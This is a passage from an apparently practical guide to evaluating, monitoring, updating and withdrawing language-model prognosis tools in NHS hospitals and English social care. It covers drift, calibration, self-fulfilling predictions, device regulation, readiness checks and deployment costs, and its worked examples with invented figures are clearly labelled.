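If she can't decide even with help, and nobody has legal authority to decide for her, staff must make the decision in her best interests. They have to consider her past and present wishes, consult her family and look for a less restrictive option. The tool's training data are a particular problem here. They record what happened to earlier people with dementia, some of whom moved into care homes because no night-time carer was available. A 60% risk may mostly reflect that shortage. The social worker should write down why a care home is or isn't right for this woman without relying on the number.

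### Inspection, transparency and device law

The Care Quality Commission inspects care providers and assesses how well councils carry out their Care Act duties, but it does not approve software. It encourages digital records because they can help staff respond faster and share information safely. A provider that acts on a tool's score still has to show that each person's care is safe and suits them.

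Public bodies can publish an algorithmic transparency record, a standard form that explains what a tool does, which data it uses and how staff check it. The government has required central departments to publish these records but has only encouraged councils to do so. A council should publish one anyway, and state whether the tool's predictions reflect people's need for care or the care provided in the past. The scheme does not cover private care companies.

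Medical device law applies in social care as it does in hospitals, so a tool that warns staff that an individual resident's heart failure is getting worse is probably a medical device, even if the buyer is a care home with no clinical staff.

### Guidance, and the people it is for

The main guidance for providers is the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (29 September 2026). It says that a member of care staff must review any care plan written with AI, and that there is limited evidence that generative AI produces truly personal plans. It is less careful about sensors that predict emergencies, which it says have the "capability to think independently", much like a human. A care worker who believes that may be slow to question an alert.

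The guidance refers to the Oxford Project, in which care organisations, people who draw on care and technology companies worked out how to use generative AI responsibly. Their test is whether a use supports people's rights, independence, choice and wellbeing. A prognosis tool could pass if it helps a man plan to stay at home, but not if his care home uses it to set his fees.

The Department for Education and the health department jointly issued *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (Department for Education, 2026) on 20 November. Six days later, *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reported a charity's call for more help for providers. The guidance may not provide that help. According to *AI in social care* (TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, 2026), an NHS library digest, the guidance is non-statutory and mainly for councils,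 and the departments only hope that other organisations will apply its principles.

Malley and colleagues spoke to 23 care recipients and relatives, and found that they knew little about digital records or their rights over them. Few used the online portals meant to show them the notes. At a Manchester workshop on the care home calculator, older people, social workers and managers broadly accepted the idea but worried about out-of-date data. One asked, "would it reflect present circumstances or those six months ago?" Some did not trust central government with the data. Participants wanted the calculator to support professional judgement and to consider people's strengths as well as their difficulties.

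### Training care workers

More than 1.5 million people work in social care in England, more than in the NHS, according to the Institute for Government. Most are not registered professionals, and turnover is high. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026), 52% of 1,085 providers named training costs and staff turnover as a barrier to new technology, and 39% named a lack of digital skills. The survey was voluntary, so the true figures may differ.

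Training has to be short enough to repeat for every new starter. Malley and colleagues found that gradual introduction and training made staff more willing to use digital records. For a prognosis tool, the first lesson should be how to write notes. "Ate half her dinner, usually finishes it" is useful to the next carer and to the model, unlike "all fine". Staff also need to know that they should act on their own worry about a resident even when the score is low, whom to ring, and that they must not paste notes into a public chatbot. A manager can check this in 20 minutes by showing a new worker an invented resident who has a low score and has stopped drinking, and asking what they would do.

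### What a small provider can do

A care home with 40 residents has too few people to test a prognosis tool. If 12 residents go into hospital in six months and the tool flagged eight of them, its measured sensitivity is 67%, but the true figure could be from about 35% to 90%. The home has to rely on tests by a larger body, such as the council, the integrated care board or a group of providers.

Before using a prognosis tool, a care provider can get its records in order. In the government's survey, 57% of providers supporting ten people or fewer had digital records, compared with 88% of the largest. Providers most often named set-up costs (73%) and licence fees (70%) as barriers. By June 2026, almost 76.5% of care services had an up-to-date Data Security and Protection Toolkit, an online self-assessment of how they protect personal data, according to Care Management Matters (2026). Completing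 the toolkit is a realistic first step for the other services.

If a supplier then offers a risk score, perhaps as a free extra in the record system, the manager can ask:

- What exactly does it predict, and is that an event or a service somebody received?
- Who tested it, and on people in care homes or in hospital?
- What does it show when a night shift hasn't written its notes?
- Can the home switch it off and keep its records?

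If the answers are unclear, the manager should not use the score. A paper checklist of early signs of illness, such as eating less or new confusion, costs almost nothing, and a worker who spots a sign can ring the GP the same day.

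## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing the tool

A prognosis tool that passed its local test can get worse even if nobody changes it, because patients, treatments and record systems change. Its performance can also change suddenly if the supplier replaces the language model inside it. A tool that works well can appear inaccurate, because staff who act on its predictions change the outcomes. A trust has to work out which of these has happened before it updates the tool or switches it off.

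### What to measure, and how often

Site A, the invented hospital, discharges 10,000 patients a year. Its tool flags 1,775 of them, and 500 come back within 30 days. The trust can compare each week's results with these figures from the local test.

| Measure | How often | What Site A expects | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, late or shortened notes on each ward | Daily | The rate seen in the silent trial | A broken data feed |
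| Scores for a fixed set of 200 old records | Weekly, and after any software change | The same scores as before, within the usual variation between runs | Someone has changed the model or the code around it |
| Share of patients flagged | Weekly | About 34 of 192 | Different patients, notes or software |
| Flags that nurses remove, and patients they add | Monthly | The rates from the first three months | Worse predictions, or staff who have stopped checking |
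| Readmissions among patients the tool did not flag | Monthly | 12 or 13, each reviewed by a clinician | A hazard that the controls miss |
| Actual against predicted readmissions | Quarterly | About 125 of each | Drift, or calls that work |
| Sensitivity for each patient group | Yearly | 45% for people going to care homes, 76% for others | A group that the tool now serves worse |
| Reports of harm or near misses | As each one arrives | Few | A fault that needs action the same day |

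Some of these numbers will change by chance. If each patient has a 17.75% chance of a flag, the standard deviation of the weekly count is √(192 × 0.1775 × 0.8225), or about 5.3. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the count falls below 18 or rises above 50, which will rarely happen by chance. At two standard deviations, a false alarm comes about one week in 20. With ten such measures, there would be at least one false alarm in about two weeks out of five, and staff would soon ignore them.

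Continuing to calculate LACE, the older readmission score, in the background helps to explain a rise in the tool's flags. If LACE scores rise too, the patients are probably sicker; if not, the fault is more likely to be in the tool or its data.

Changes in how often nurses overrule the tool are harder to interpret. If nurses used to remove 15% of flags and now remove 3%, either the predictions have improved or the nurses have stopped reading the notes. Delegates at a February 2026 event, described in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, suggested watching for shorter review times and less feedback from staff, though they accepted that both can have other causes. Site A could repeat the practice cases from its training, with wrong scores mixed in, and see whether nurses still catch the errors.

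### Waiting for outcomes

Site A finds out within a month whether its predictions were right, but a hospital that predicts death within a year has to wait a year, and by then it may have scored thousands of people with a faulty tool.

Before one-year outcomes are known, a hospital can compare deaths within 90 days among new patients with those in past records. Suppose that, in the local test, 22% of patients with a predicted one-year risk of death above 50% died within 90 days. If the figure among new patients is 10% or 40%, something has changed, and the hospital knows nine months sooner. A clinician can also read 20 records a month, chosen from the highest and lowest scores, to look for obvious errors such as a low risk for a man with widespread cancer. Neither check can show that the one-year predictions are right. Until the one-year outcomes are available, a sensible rule is that staff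 may use a score to add someone to a list for a conversation or a review, but not to take anything away from anyone.

### When a good tool looks wrong

Suppose a tool flags 100 patients and correctly estimates each one's untreated risk of an event at 40%. The hospital treats all of them, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 have the event instead of 40. The tool then appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two.

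If an analyst recalibrates the tool on these results, it will predict a 20% risk for such patients. If the threshold for treatment is 30%, next year's patients get no treatment and 40 of them have the event. The analyst then finds that the tool predicts too few events and raises its predicted risks again. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that a prognostic model's success could undermine its later predictions in this way.

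An inaccurate tool would produce the same numbers. If the patients' true risk was 20% all along and the treatment did nothing, there would also be 20 events. The outcomes of treated patients cannot show which explanation is correct.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American hospitals to simulate retraining a model after doctors had acted on its predictions and prevented some deaths. After one round of retraining, the model's specificity had fallen by between 9% and 39%, depending on the simulation's assumptions. The loss might be smaller in practice, because doctors often don't act on predictions.

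### When a harmful tool looks right

The opposite error is worse because monitoring may not catch it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) considers cancer patients with fast-growing tumours, who die sooner but may benefit more from radiotherapy than other patients. A doctor who sees a poor prognosis may decide that treatment is pointless. Here is how this could happen, using invented figures for 200 patients.

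| | Fast-growing tumour | Slow-growing tumour | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's predicted risk of death within a year | 60% | 40% | |
| Deaths before the tool, when everyone had treatment | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Deaths once doctors stop treating the first group | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people have died, yet the tool now ranks patients better than before. The only sign of a problem is in the calibration, because 80 people died where the tool predicted 60. If an analyst "corrects" the predicted risk to 80%, that sign disappears, and doctors have an even stronger reason not to treat.

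Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a tool is well calibrated both before and after hospitals start using it, on the same kind of patients, then it has not changed how often the event happens at any level of predicted risk. A tool meant to prevent readmissions should therefore become less well calibrated if it succeeds. This is not a problem for a tool whose only job is to give patients an accurate estimate. But if a supplier offers years of steady calibration as proof that a treatment tool helps patients, that calibration is evidence that the tool has not changed their outcomes.

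In 2001 Becker and colleagues studied patients with bleeding in the brain and concluded that the level of medical support mattered more to the outcome than any other factor. Doctors had withdrawn support from patients they expected to do badly, and models built on those records then predicted that similar patients would die.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a *hold-out group*, a small random share of patients whose scores the software hides from staff. Their outcomes show the risk without the tool. If Site A held out one flagged patient in ten, about 178 people a year would not get a call that the tool would have prompted, and about 35 of them would be readmitted. If 44% of those readmissions were preventable and a call prevented a quarter of those, the hold-out would cause about four extra readmissions a year. The estimate would still be rough, since the measured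 readmission rate could be anywhere from 14% to 26% if the true rate were 20%.

Four readmissions seem acceptable in order to find out whether a service that takes 592 nurse hours works, particularly where there are too few nurses to ring everybody anyway. Hiding a prediction that could save a life would be much harder to justify.

| Remedy | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Record what staff did after each score | The minimum needed for any later analysis | A click or two for each patient |
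| Hold-out group | A direct estimate of risk without the tool | Some patients miss help, and the trust needs ethical advice |
| A model that predicts risk under a stated treatment, such as "if nobody rings" | A figure that stays meaningful after staff start acting on it | Good treatment records, and an assumption that treated and untreated patients don't differ in hidden ways |
| Correct the results using a treatment effect from a trial | A quick check on whether the tool is still right | A trial has to exist, and its uncertainty carries over |
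| Leave the model unchanged | Protection from learning the wrong lesson | Real drift goes uncorrected |

In the example of 100 patients, if a trial showed that treatment halves the risk, the analyst could divide the observed 20% by 0.5 to recover the original 40%. If the trial's margin of error ran from a 30% reduction to a 65% reduction, the original risk could be anywhere from 29% to 57%.

None of these shows whether patients are better off overall. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that hospitals should judge a tool by how its use changes outcomes rather than by how accurate it remains. Measuring that change again requires a trial, though a hold-out group kept for several years amounts to a small one.

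### Drift

Drift is a change in patients, care, recording or software that alters a tool's performance after it was tested. EuroSCORE, which European surgeons built from data on operations in 1995, estimated the chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) followed its performance in British hospitals. Between 2001 and 2011 the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% because surgeons were operating on older and sicker people. Over the same period the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so by the end the score predicted more than two and a half times as many deaths as occurred. A patient told that the risk was nearly 8% might have refused an operation that was much safer.

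Drift can also happen within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model at 24 American hospitals as Covid-19 arrived. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020. Covid causes fever and fast breathing, as sepsis does, so these signs became weaker evidence of sepsis. Hospitals could see the problem in the share of patients flagged long before anyone could have confirmed which of them had sepsis.

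Once a trust has found the cause, the mildest repair is to multiply every patient's odds by the same factor until the predicted total matches the actual one. If the factor is 0.7, a risk of 10% (odds of 0.111) becomes 7.2%. The ranking of patients stays the same, but at a threshold of 10%, everyone whose old risk was between 10% and 13.7% loses their call. If the ranking has got worse, the trust has to retrain the model on recent records. If only one ward or patient group is affected, it can stop using the tool there. These repairs assume that the gap comes from drift. If it exists because the calls are working, lowering the predicted risks would withdraw calls from patients who benefit.

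### When the supplier changes the language model

EuroSCORE was a fixed formula, so any drift came from outside it, but a tool built on a supplier's general model can itself change. Delegates at the MHRA workshop, discussing a language model that summarises NHS records, pointed out that a manufacturer can change the underlying model, the rules for using it, the information it receives or its settings, and that a change to one can affect the others. They thought small changes to prompts were fairly low-risk but replacing the underlying model was riskier, and they were concerned that this might happen without clear visibility.

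That concern is reasonable. The two Llama models in the Finnish study had similar accuracy but very different calibration, so a supplier could truthfully describe a swap between them as "no loss of accuracy" even though the swap moved hundreds of people across the threshold.

*Version pinning* means that the contract names the exact model, prompt and settings, and the supplier may not change them without notice. The software should store the version with every score, so that staff can later find everyone affected by a faulty version. Pinning is only temporary if the model runs on the supplier's computers, because companies retire old models.

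Before a change, Site A should run both versions on last year's discharges and then side by side on live data, with the new scores hidden. As well as comparing AUROCs, the team should count the patients whom only one version flags and have a clinician read those records. It should also run the old version twice, since some models give different answers to the same record. If the old version's two runs differ on 20 patients in 1,000, a difference of 25 between the old and new versions is weak evidence of a real change.

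Small updates can add up to a large change in the tool's predictions. Suppose the trust accepts any update that moves the average predicted risk by less than 5%, and five updates in a row each lower it by 4%. All five would pass, but the average would be 18% lower than in the version the trust first tested. MHRA workshop delegates strongly agreed that someone needs to track this cumulative effect. The simplest way is to compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. The trust also needs to add newer notes to the comparison records, since notes from 2026 will become less representative of its patients over time, but it should keep the old set so that it can still measure change from the start.

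*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. It works only if the trust has kept the old model, its threshold, its calibration and the code that prepares its input, and has tried rolling back recently. The delegates warned that going back to working without AI may be unrealistic once staffing and habits have changed. For example, a hospital that has moved its discharge nurses to other work cannot restore its old service immediately.

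### What the rules require

Post-market surveillance is the manufacturer's duty to keep checking a device after selling it. New regulations for Great Britain became law on 16 December 2024, according to the MHRA (2025), and have applied since June 2025. A manufacturer must have a written surveillance plan, collect evidence about the device for as long as people use it, and act on what it finds. It must normally report a serious incident to the MHRA within 15 days, or within ten if somebody has died. Manufacturers must update their surveillance report every three years for Class I devices and every two for Class IIa, which is slow for software that may change monthly. These duties don't apply to a trust that built its own tool for its own patients, so it should write its own plan.

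Staff and patients can report problems with medical devices, including software, through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own reporting centres for devices. Trusts in England also log patient safety incidents in a national NHS system. A useful report gives the tool's version, the time of the score, the notes the tool used and what staff did next.

According to HTN, evidence to the National Commission described under-reporting and low awareness of Yellow Card. Missed patients are a further problem for prognosis tools, because a nurse won't report someone who never appeared on her call list. Site A therefore reviews the 12 or 13 unflagged patients who come back each month, and any case where a call would probably have helped should be reported as an incident.

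According to HTN's summary, the Commission's proposals for continuous monitoring would have manufacturers report on performance more regularly and follow a set process for disclosing that a product is getting worse. The MHRA says the public could search for safety information about a particular device, including incidents. That would help buyers a lot, because a trust cannot easily find out today whether another hospital has switched a tool off. None of this is law yet.

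### Approving changes in advance

Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* explains that, under current British rules, a software change can trigger an assessment of its significance and then recertification by an approved body. This protects patients from careless updates, but it also discourages manufacturers from fixing tools that have drifted. The Commission concluded that the framework does not make timely updating easy.

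In the United States, manufacturers can use a *predetermined change control plan* to update a device. Congress gave the FDA the power to approve these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device, describes the intended changes, the tests each one must pass and the likely effect on benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking approval again. For example, a readmission tool's plan might allow yearly retraining on new discharge notes if the AUROC stays above 0.78 and calibration holds in every named patient group. The plan could not allow the company to start selling the tool for children.

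*Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, published by the MHRA, sets out five guiding principles agreed with the FDA and Health Canada. Britain has no formal legal route for these plans yet. Draft regulations published in 2026 would create one, but they may change after consultation, according to Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*. The MHRA's draft guidance on managing changes is due by the end of December and does not appear to have been published by 5 December, so a trust signing a contract this month should not assume what it will contain.

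Workshop delegates thought that most swaps of the underlying language model would fall outside such a plan, and that it should not cover any change the manufacturer cannot monitor. Both limits seem right. Plans for retraining have a further problem. If their pass marks are based on accuracy, the cancer tool described earlier would pass, because its AUROC went up as patients died. For a tool that guides treatment, the plan should set out how the manufacturer will allow for the effects of treatment in its new data. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026) record that commissioners wanted surveillance built into these plans, which would be a first step.

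When a change to the tool has been approved, the trust still has to repeat its local test and update its safety case, because the change is new to the hospital.

### Deciding when to stop

A trust should write its stopping rules before the tool goes live, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it. Site A's rules might look like this.

| Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Key inputs are missing for more than 5% of a day's patients | Hide that day's scores | The software, automatically |
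| The 200 fixed records get different scores with no planned update | Hide all scores and return to the last tested version | The data lead on duty |
| Weekly flags fall outside 18 to 50 twice running | Nurses check every flag against the notes while analysts look for the cause | The clinical lead |
| More than 149 readmissions in a quarter when the tool predicted 125 | Pause the tool unless the cause is clear and harmless | The clinical lead and the clinical safety officer |
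| A wrong score probably contributed to a death or serious injury | Stop at once, for one patient group or for everyone | The clinical safety officer |
| No sign after 18 months that the calls prevent readmissions | Withdraw the tool, and perhaps the calls | The board |

The table deliberately leaves out a lower-than-expected number of readmissions. This may mean that the calls are working, so it is a reason to look at the hold-out group.

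The clinical safety officer needs a deputy with the same power at night and at weekends, and neither should have to ask the supplier before using it. Any nurse should be able to ignore the scores on their own list and report why.

The nurse should keep making the phone calls after the tool is switched off. On the first morning she can work from the last reliable list, and after that she can use LACE, as in any outage. She will find fewer of the patients who are later readmitted, so staff should point out the phone number on the discharge leaflet to everyone who leaves that week.

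The trust then has to find the people the fault affected. If the tool underestimated risk for ten days, about 274 patients went home in that time and it should have flagged around 49 of them. The analysts can rescore all 274 with the last good version and give the nurse the names of the patients the tool missed, starting with the most recent discharges, since those patients have the most to gain from a late call.

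To withdraw a tool permanently, the trust has to do more than hide the scores. It also has to tell the wards, GPs and anyone else who received them, and end the supplier's access to records. It should keep the model, the logs and the safety case, because a patient normally has three years to bring a claim after learning of the harm. Old scores may also remain in discharge notes and letters. Analysts should remove them before training a replacement, or the new model may learn to copy the old one's predictions.

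## Judging whether an organisation is ready

Before a trust switches on a prognosis tool, someone from outside the project, such as a non-executive director or a clinician from another trust, should check that each part of the work is finished. The table divides the work into ten points. At each one, the trust either continues or stops, and a named person signs.

| Point | Evidence to ask for | What proves nothing | Who signs |
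|---|---|---|---|
| Need | A count of patients with the problem, and how many the present method finds | A supplier's estimate of national savings | Clinical lead |
| Permission to use the data | The finished data protection impact assessment, and approvals that name this project | An email describing the data as anonymous | Caldicott Guardian, who protects patients' confidentiality |
| Device status | A certificate or registration whose wording matches the planned use | A UKCA or CE logo in a brochure | Medical device safety officer |
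| Data feed | A month of live logs, with the number of patients who got no score | A demonstration on the supplier's laptop | Chief information officer |
| Local test | Calibration, subgroup results and a comparison with the present method, all on the trust's own patients | The supplier's AUROC from another hospital | Head of analytics |
| Safety case | The control for each hazard, its owner and proof that it works | A policy with no owner | Clinical safety officer |
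| Staff and follow-up | Funded hours on a rota, practice-case results, and written agreement from services that will take referrals | An attendance list from a training day | Chief nurse |
| Contract | The exact model version, notice of changes, and a plan in case the supplier fails | A letter of intent | Head of procurement |
| Cost | Five years of costs, including staff time, set against the gain over the present method | The licence price | Finance director |
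| Monitoring and stopping | The name of this week's checker, and the record of a switch-off rehearsal | A dashboard that nobody opens | Medical director |

A reviewer can test some of these points in an afternoon. For the last one, she could ring at eight on a Saturday evening to try to reach the person who is supposed to be able to switch the tool off. If nobody answers, the trust fails that point, however good its policy is. A pass lapses when the tool, the ward or the supplier changes.

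### The AI Diagnostic Fund

No trust appears to have worked through all these points for a language-model prognosis tool. The best-studied comparison is the AI Diagnostic Fund. NHS England used it to give £21 million to 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, in 12 regional imaging networks, to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. The tools mark images that may show cancer or another serious problem so that staff can look at those first, but a person still makes every decision.

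*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from University College London, examined how the trusts bought the tools and got them ready. The team carried out 51 interviews with staff and suppliers between March and September 2024, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents. They covered ten networks and looked closely at two trusts in each of three. Two networks did not take part, one because it was having so much trouble with the tools, so the study may understate the difficulties.

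| Stage | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied closely |
| First trusts using the tools | December 2023 | April or May 2024 (the team's two reports differ) |
| Spread | No published target for each month | 24 of 66 trusts by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

The contracts were therefore four to ten months late, and Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* reported the same range. In those three networks, another two to six months passed between signing and first use.

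Buying took longer than planned, partly because the panels had so much to read. Each network received between four and nine tenders, some with long technical documents, and some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the products apart. Suppliers did little to adapt their tenders to local computer systems. Losing suppliers questioned the decisions in every network, and some alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks also had no power to sign contracts for their member trusts. In some networks, one trust signed first and the others adopted its contract. In others, each trust arranged its own, which added several weeks.

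IT caused more delay because trusts use different radiology systems, and suppliers often had to connect the same tool separately at each trust. One network avoided this because its trusts were already on common systems. Another used the programme to move its trusts onto common systems, which delayed this project but should help later ones.

Trusts had their own safety and data protection forms, and many would not or could not accept anyone else's. Some approval groups rarely met. In one case a clinical safety officer joined a long project meeting to go through the hazards, and approval came faster.

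Staff did much of this during a busy winter. Interviewees said a dedicated project manager made an important difference, and where there was none, clinicians and network staff did that work on top of their own jobs. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, add that some staff still lacked confidence after training and had wanted cases to practise on.

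### What the chest tools achieved

By July 2026 the tools were in everyday use at 64 trusts and supported one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026). This was about two and a half years after the planned start.

The benefits are less clear. Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) describes the second phase of a study. Where the researchers could measure it, the AI had moved about 90% of images that looked highly suspicious of cancer up the queue. Some trusts then followed up more patients and others fewer, and the researchers could not say why. Overall costs were lower than before the tools, and the gain in patients' health was negligible. One supplier went bankrupt, and the trust using its tool had to stop.

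A randomised trial of similar software shows why faster reports may not help patients much. UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, reported the results of LungIMPACT, which covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five trusts. Using AI to put abnormal images first cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34. Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with the AI and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but very few patients in the trial got one that quickly. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said the bottleneck is in the steps after reporting.

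### Which lessons carry over

A readmission tool would probably face similar delays, because few of them were related to X-rays. The lesson from LungIMPACT also applies, since a better call list is little use if the nurse has no visits to offer. The chief nurse therefore signs only with written agreement from other services.

Trusts also need figures from before they introduce the tool, and seven of the ten networks struggled to supply them. Ramsay and colleagues found that in some networks, other changes, such as reorganised reporting, were already shortening waits before anyone switched the AI on. A hospital that starts calling patients and adopts a new discharge process in the same month will not know which change prevented readmissions.

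Other lessons from the fund's chest X-ray tools apply less well to prognosis tools. Staff were told to read the X-ray before looking at the AI's opinion, so the tool gave them a second view of an image that somebody would examine anyway. A readmission flag determines which patients the nurse examines, and nobody looks again at most of the patients it leaves out. X-rays come in a standard format, while discharge notes vary from ward to ward, so a language model needs more local testing. The chest X-ray suppliers had also passed checks for a national buying list before they could bid, and a trust buying a prognosis tool may have no such list. On these points, the fund's experience probably understates the work involved.

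### People and money

The researchers told the Nuffield Trust that many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor the tools, and that this did not seem to have affected which sites got funding. This is a strong argument for checking readiness before awarding funding.

National figures give only a rough idea of readiness. Most trusts have electronic records and are live on the Federated Data Platform, but that doesn't show whether they can extract discharge notes from their systems. A reviewer should also ask for the trust's latest digital maturity assessment for NHS England, bearing in mind that trusts score themselves. There appears to be no current national count of NHS staff who can test or monitor a model, so the reviewer should check whether a named analyst at the trust has time to do this.

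*NHS to use AI for faster care delivery* (Aldane, July 2026) reports plans for a major rollout of AI tools as part of a £10 billion national programme. *NHS £10bn AI Investment Lacks Robust Evidence Framework, BMJ Analysis Finds* (GMJ News, 2026) treats the whole sum as AI spending and puts the promised benefits at £41 billion. The total matches what the government set aside in 2025 for NHS technology in general, so the share for AI is probably much smaller. According to GMJ News, the BMJ's criticism is that digital systems face far weaker evidence standards than medicines. That seems fair, given that the chest tools reached dozens of trusts before anyone had measured their effect on patients.

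### What a deployment costs

Published costs are scarce. The AI Diagnostic Fund granted an average of about £318,000 a trust, but this isn't what trusts spent, and researchers found notable gaps in their spending records. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* cites an American estimate of $1.7 million over five years for a platform with four tools, or $425,000 a tool, including labour and service fees. That health system recovered the cost through extra procedures, which a readmission service does not generate. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point*, nearly all of 31 studies of radiology AI found it cost-effective, but fewer than half included the cost of adopting it.

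Here is what the readmission tool might cost Site A, the invented hospital that discharges 10,000 patients a year. The prices and days are also invented, with project staff at £400 a day and nurses at £40 an hour.

| Item | Basis | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Flat fee | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Computing | 200 million tokens at £1 per million | £200 | £200 |
| Integration | 60 days, then 10 | £24,000 | £4,000 |
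| Safety, legal work and testing | 90 days, then 20 | £36,000 | £8,000 |
| Project manager | 110 days | £44,000 | None |
| Monitoring | 45 days | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| Phone calls | 592 hours | £23,700 | £23,700 |
| Total | | £185,900 | £93,900 |

This comes to about £560,000 over five years. The licence accounts for little more than a third of that and computing for almost none, so a cheaper model would barely change the total.

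Site A's tool finds 100 more of the year's readmissions than LACE does. If 44% of those are preventable and calls prevent a quarter of the preventable ones, using the tool prevents 11 more readmissions a year. Each of these costs the trust about £8,000 to prevent, excluding the calls, which it would make anyway. That is probably more than the admission would have cost.

The trust could spend the money on nurses instead. The full budget averages £112,000 a year, which would pay for about 2,800 hours of their time, or 8,400 calls. Ringing 8,400 of the 10,000 patients at random would reach about 420 of the 500 who come back, while the tool finds 350. On these figures, the tool makes sense only if the trust has money but can't find the nurses, as often happens in the NHS. A larger hospital would do better with the tool, because most of the costs don't grow with the number of patients.

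### Site A's result

Site A passes eight of the ten points. Its data permissions and device registration are in order, its local test is sound as long as nurses choose the care-home patients themselves, and it has put the call hours on a rota. It fails on cost and on monitoring.

The business case gave only the licence price and the supplier's estimate of savings, so the finance director could not compare the tool with hiring more nurses. The trust's monitoring policy assigns the work to "the digital team". The analyst who ran the local test went back to her old post in October, and nobody has checked the daily count of missing notes since. The clinical safety officer has no deputy at weekends.

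The trust should not go live. It can keep the tool running silently, which costs little, while it works on both failures. Appointing an analyst for one day a week, training a deputy and rehearsing a switch-off might take three months. Meanwhile, the chief nurse can advertise for more discharge nurses. If she fills the posts, the trust should drop the tool, keep LACE and ring more people.

If the posts stay empty, Site A could ask two hospitals of similar size to share the licence, the project manager and the monitoring analyst. If the supplier charged the three together what it would have charged one, the cost per extra readmission prevented would halve to about £4,000. A joint contract might take another four months, and each hospital would still need its own local test. Site A could then start about seven months from now. The chest contracts ran four to ten months late, so the board should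 plan for a possible wait of well over a year.

### A toolbox and a certificate

The National Commission recommended that the health departments build an AI readiness toolbox, according to HTN. A provider would use it to assess its own readiness for a specific medical product, put the necessary risk controls in place and set up its governance. Providers that shared their methods would get access to a collection of other organisations' practice. This might have saved the chest networks some work, although they did share documents at national meetings.

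The government accepted the recommendation in October and, according to the MHRA, will take a coordinated approach across the UK. The toolbox does not appear to exist yet, and the roadmap that should give its release date is due by spring 2027. The toolbox's main weakness will be that organisations assess themselves. This could matter a great deal if staged authorisation goes ahead, because hospitals that want early access to new tools would have a reason to score themselves generously.

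In the United States, healthcare organisations can seek certification of their AI use from an outside body. The Joint Commission, which sets standards for American hospitals, announced in June 2025 that it would develop guidance and a certification programme with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit body. The guidance followed that September, according to DHInsights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026), and the certification opened in June 2026. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Joint Commission designed the programme for small rural clinics as well as large health systems.

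The certificate is voluntary. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the certificate's standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training, but the programme does not assess individual AI products or whether a particular use is appropriate. A certified hospital could still run a badly calibrated readmission tool. The British toolbox would be tied to specific products, which is more useful to a ward, but it would lack an outside check. A trust can add one by working through a product's checklist and asking a neighbouring trust to review the evidence.

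### Assessing once or in every trust

The main argument for assessing each tool once, nationally, is that it would avoid waste. The ten networks in the chest study ran separate competitions, read about 66 tenders between them and chose only two of the 16 suppliers that bid. If 66 trusts each spent £36,000 on safety, legal work and testing, as Site A did, the total for one tool would be nearly £2.4 million. *Aligning vision and reality* (Das-Gupta and Begley, 2026), by two leaders of the Health Innovation Network South London, calls for national platforms that independently test algorithms with shared benchmark datasets, and for the assessment to include cost-effectiveness. Small trusts would gain most, since they have the fewest people able to question a supplier.

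Local assessment is necessary because results vary between sites. Epic's second sepsis model needed an alert threshold of 14 at one American health system and 37 at another to catch the same share of cases. AuntMinnieEurope reports that even proven tools need a new business case at each hospital, because trusts run their services so differently that a single national cost model rarely works for all of them. Language models may also have been trained on a national benchmark's records, so testers would have to keep the records secret and replace them regularly.

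It makes sense to do checks nationally when the result would be the same everywhere. These include the tool's medical device status, the supplier's security and finances, how the model handles reworded notes, and whether it leaks records from its training data. Each trust would still test its own data feed, calibration, patient groups, threshold, staffing and cost. Before any national body exists, trusts could start sharing the work by accepting one another's hazard logs and data protection forms and adding only what differs on their own wards.
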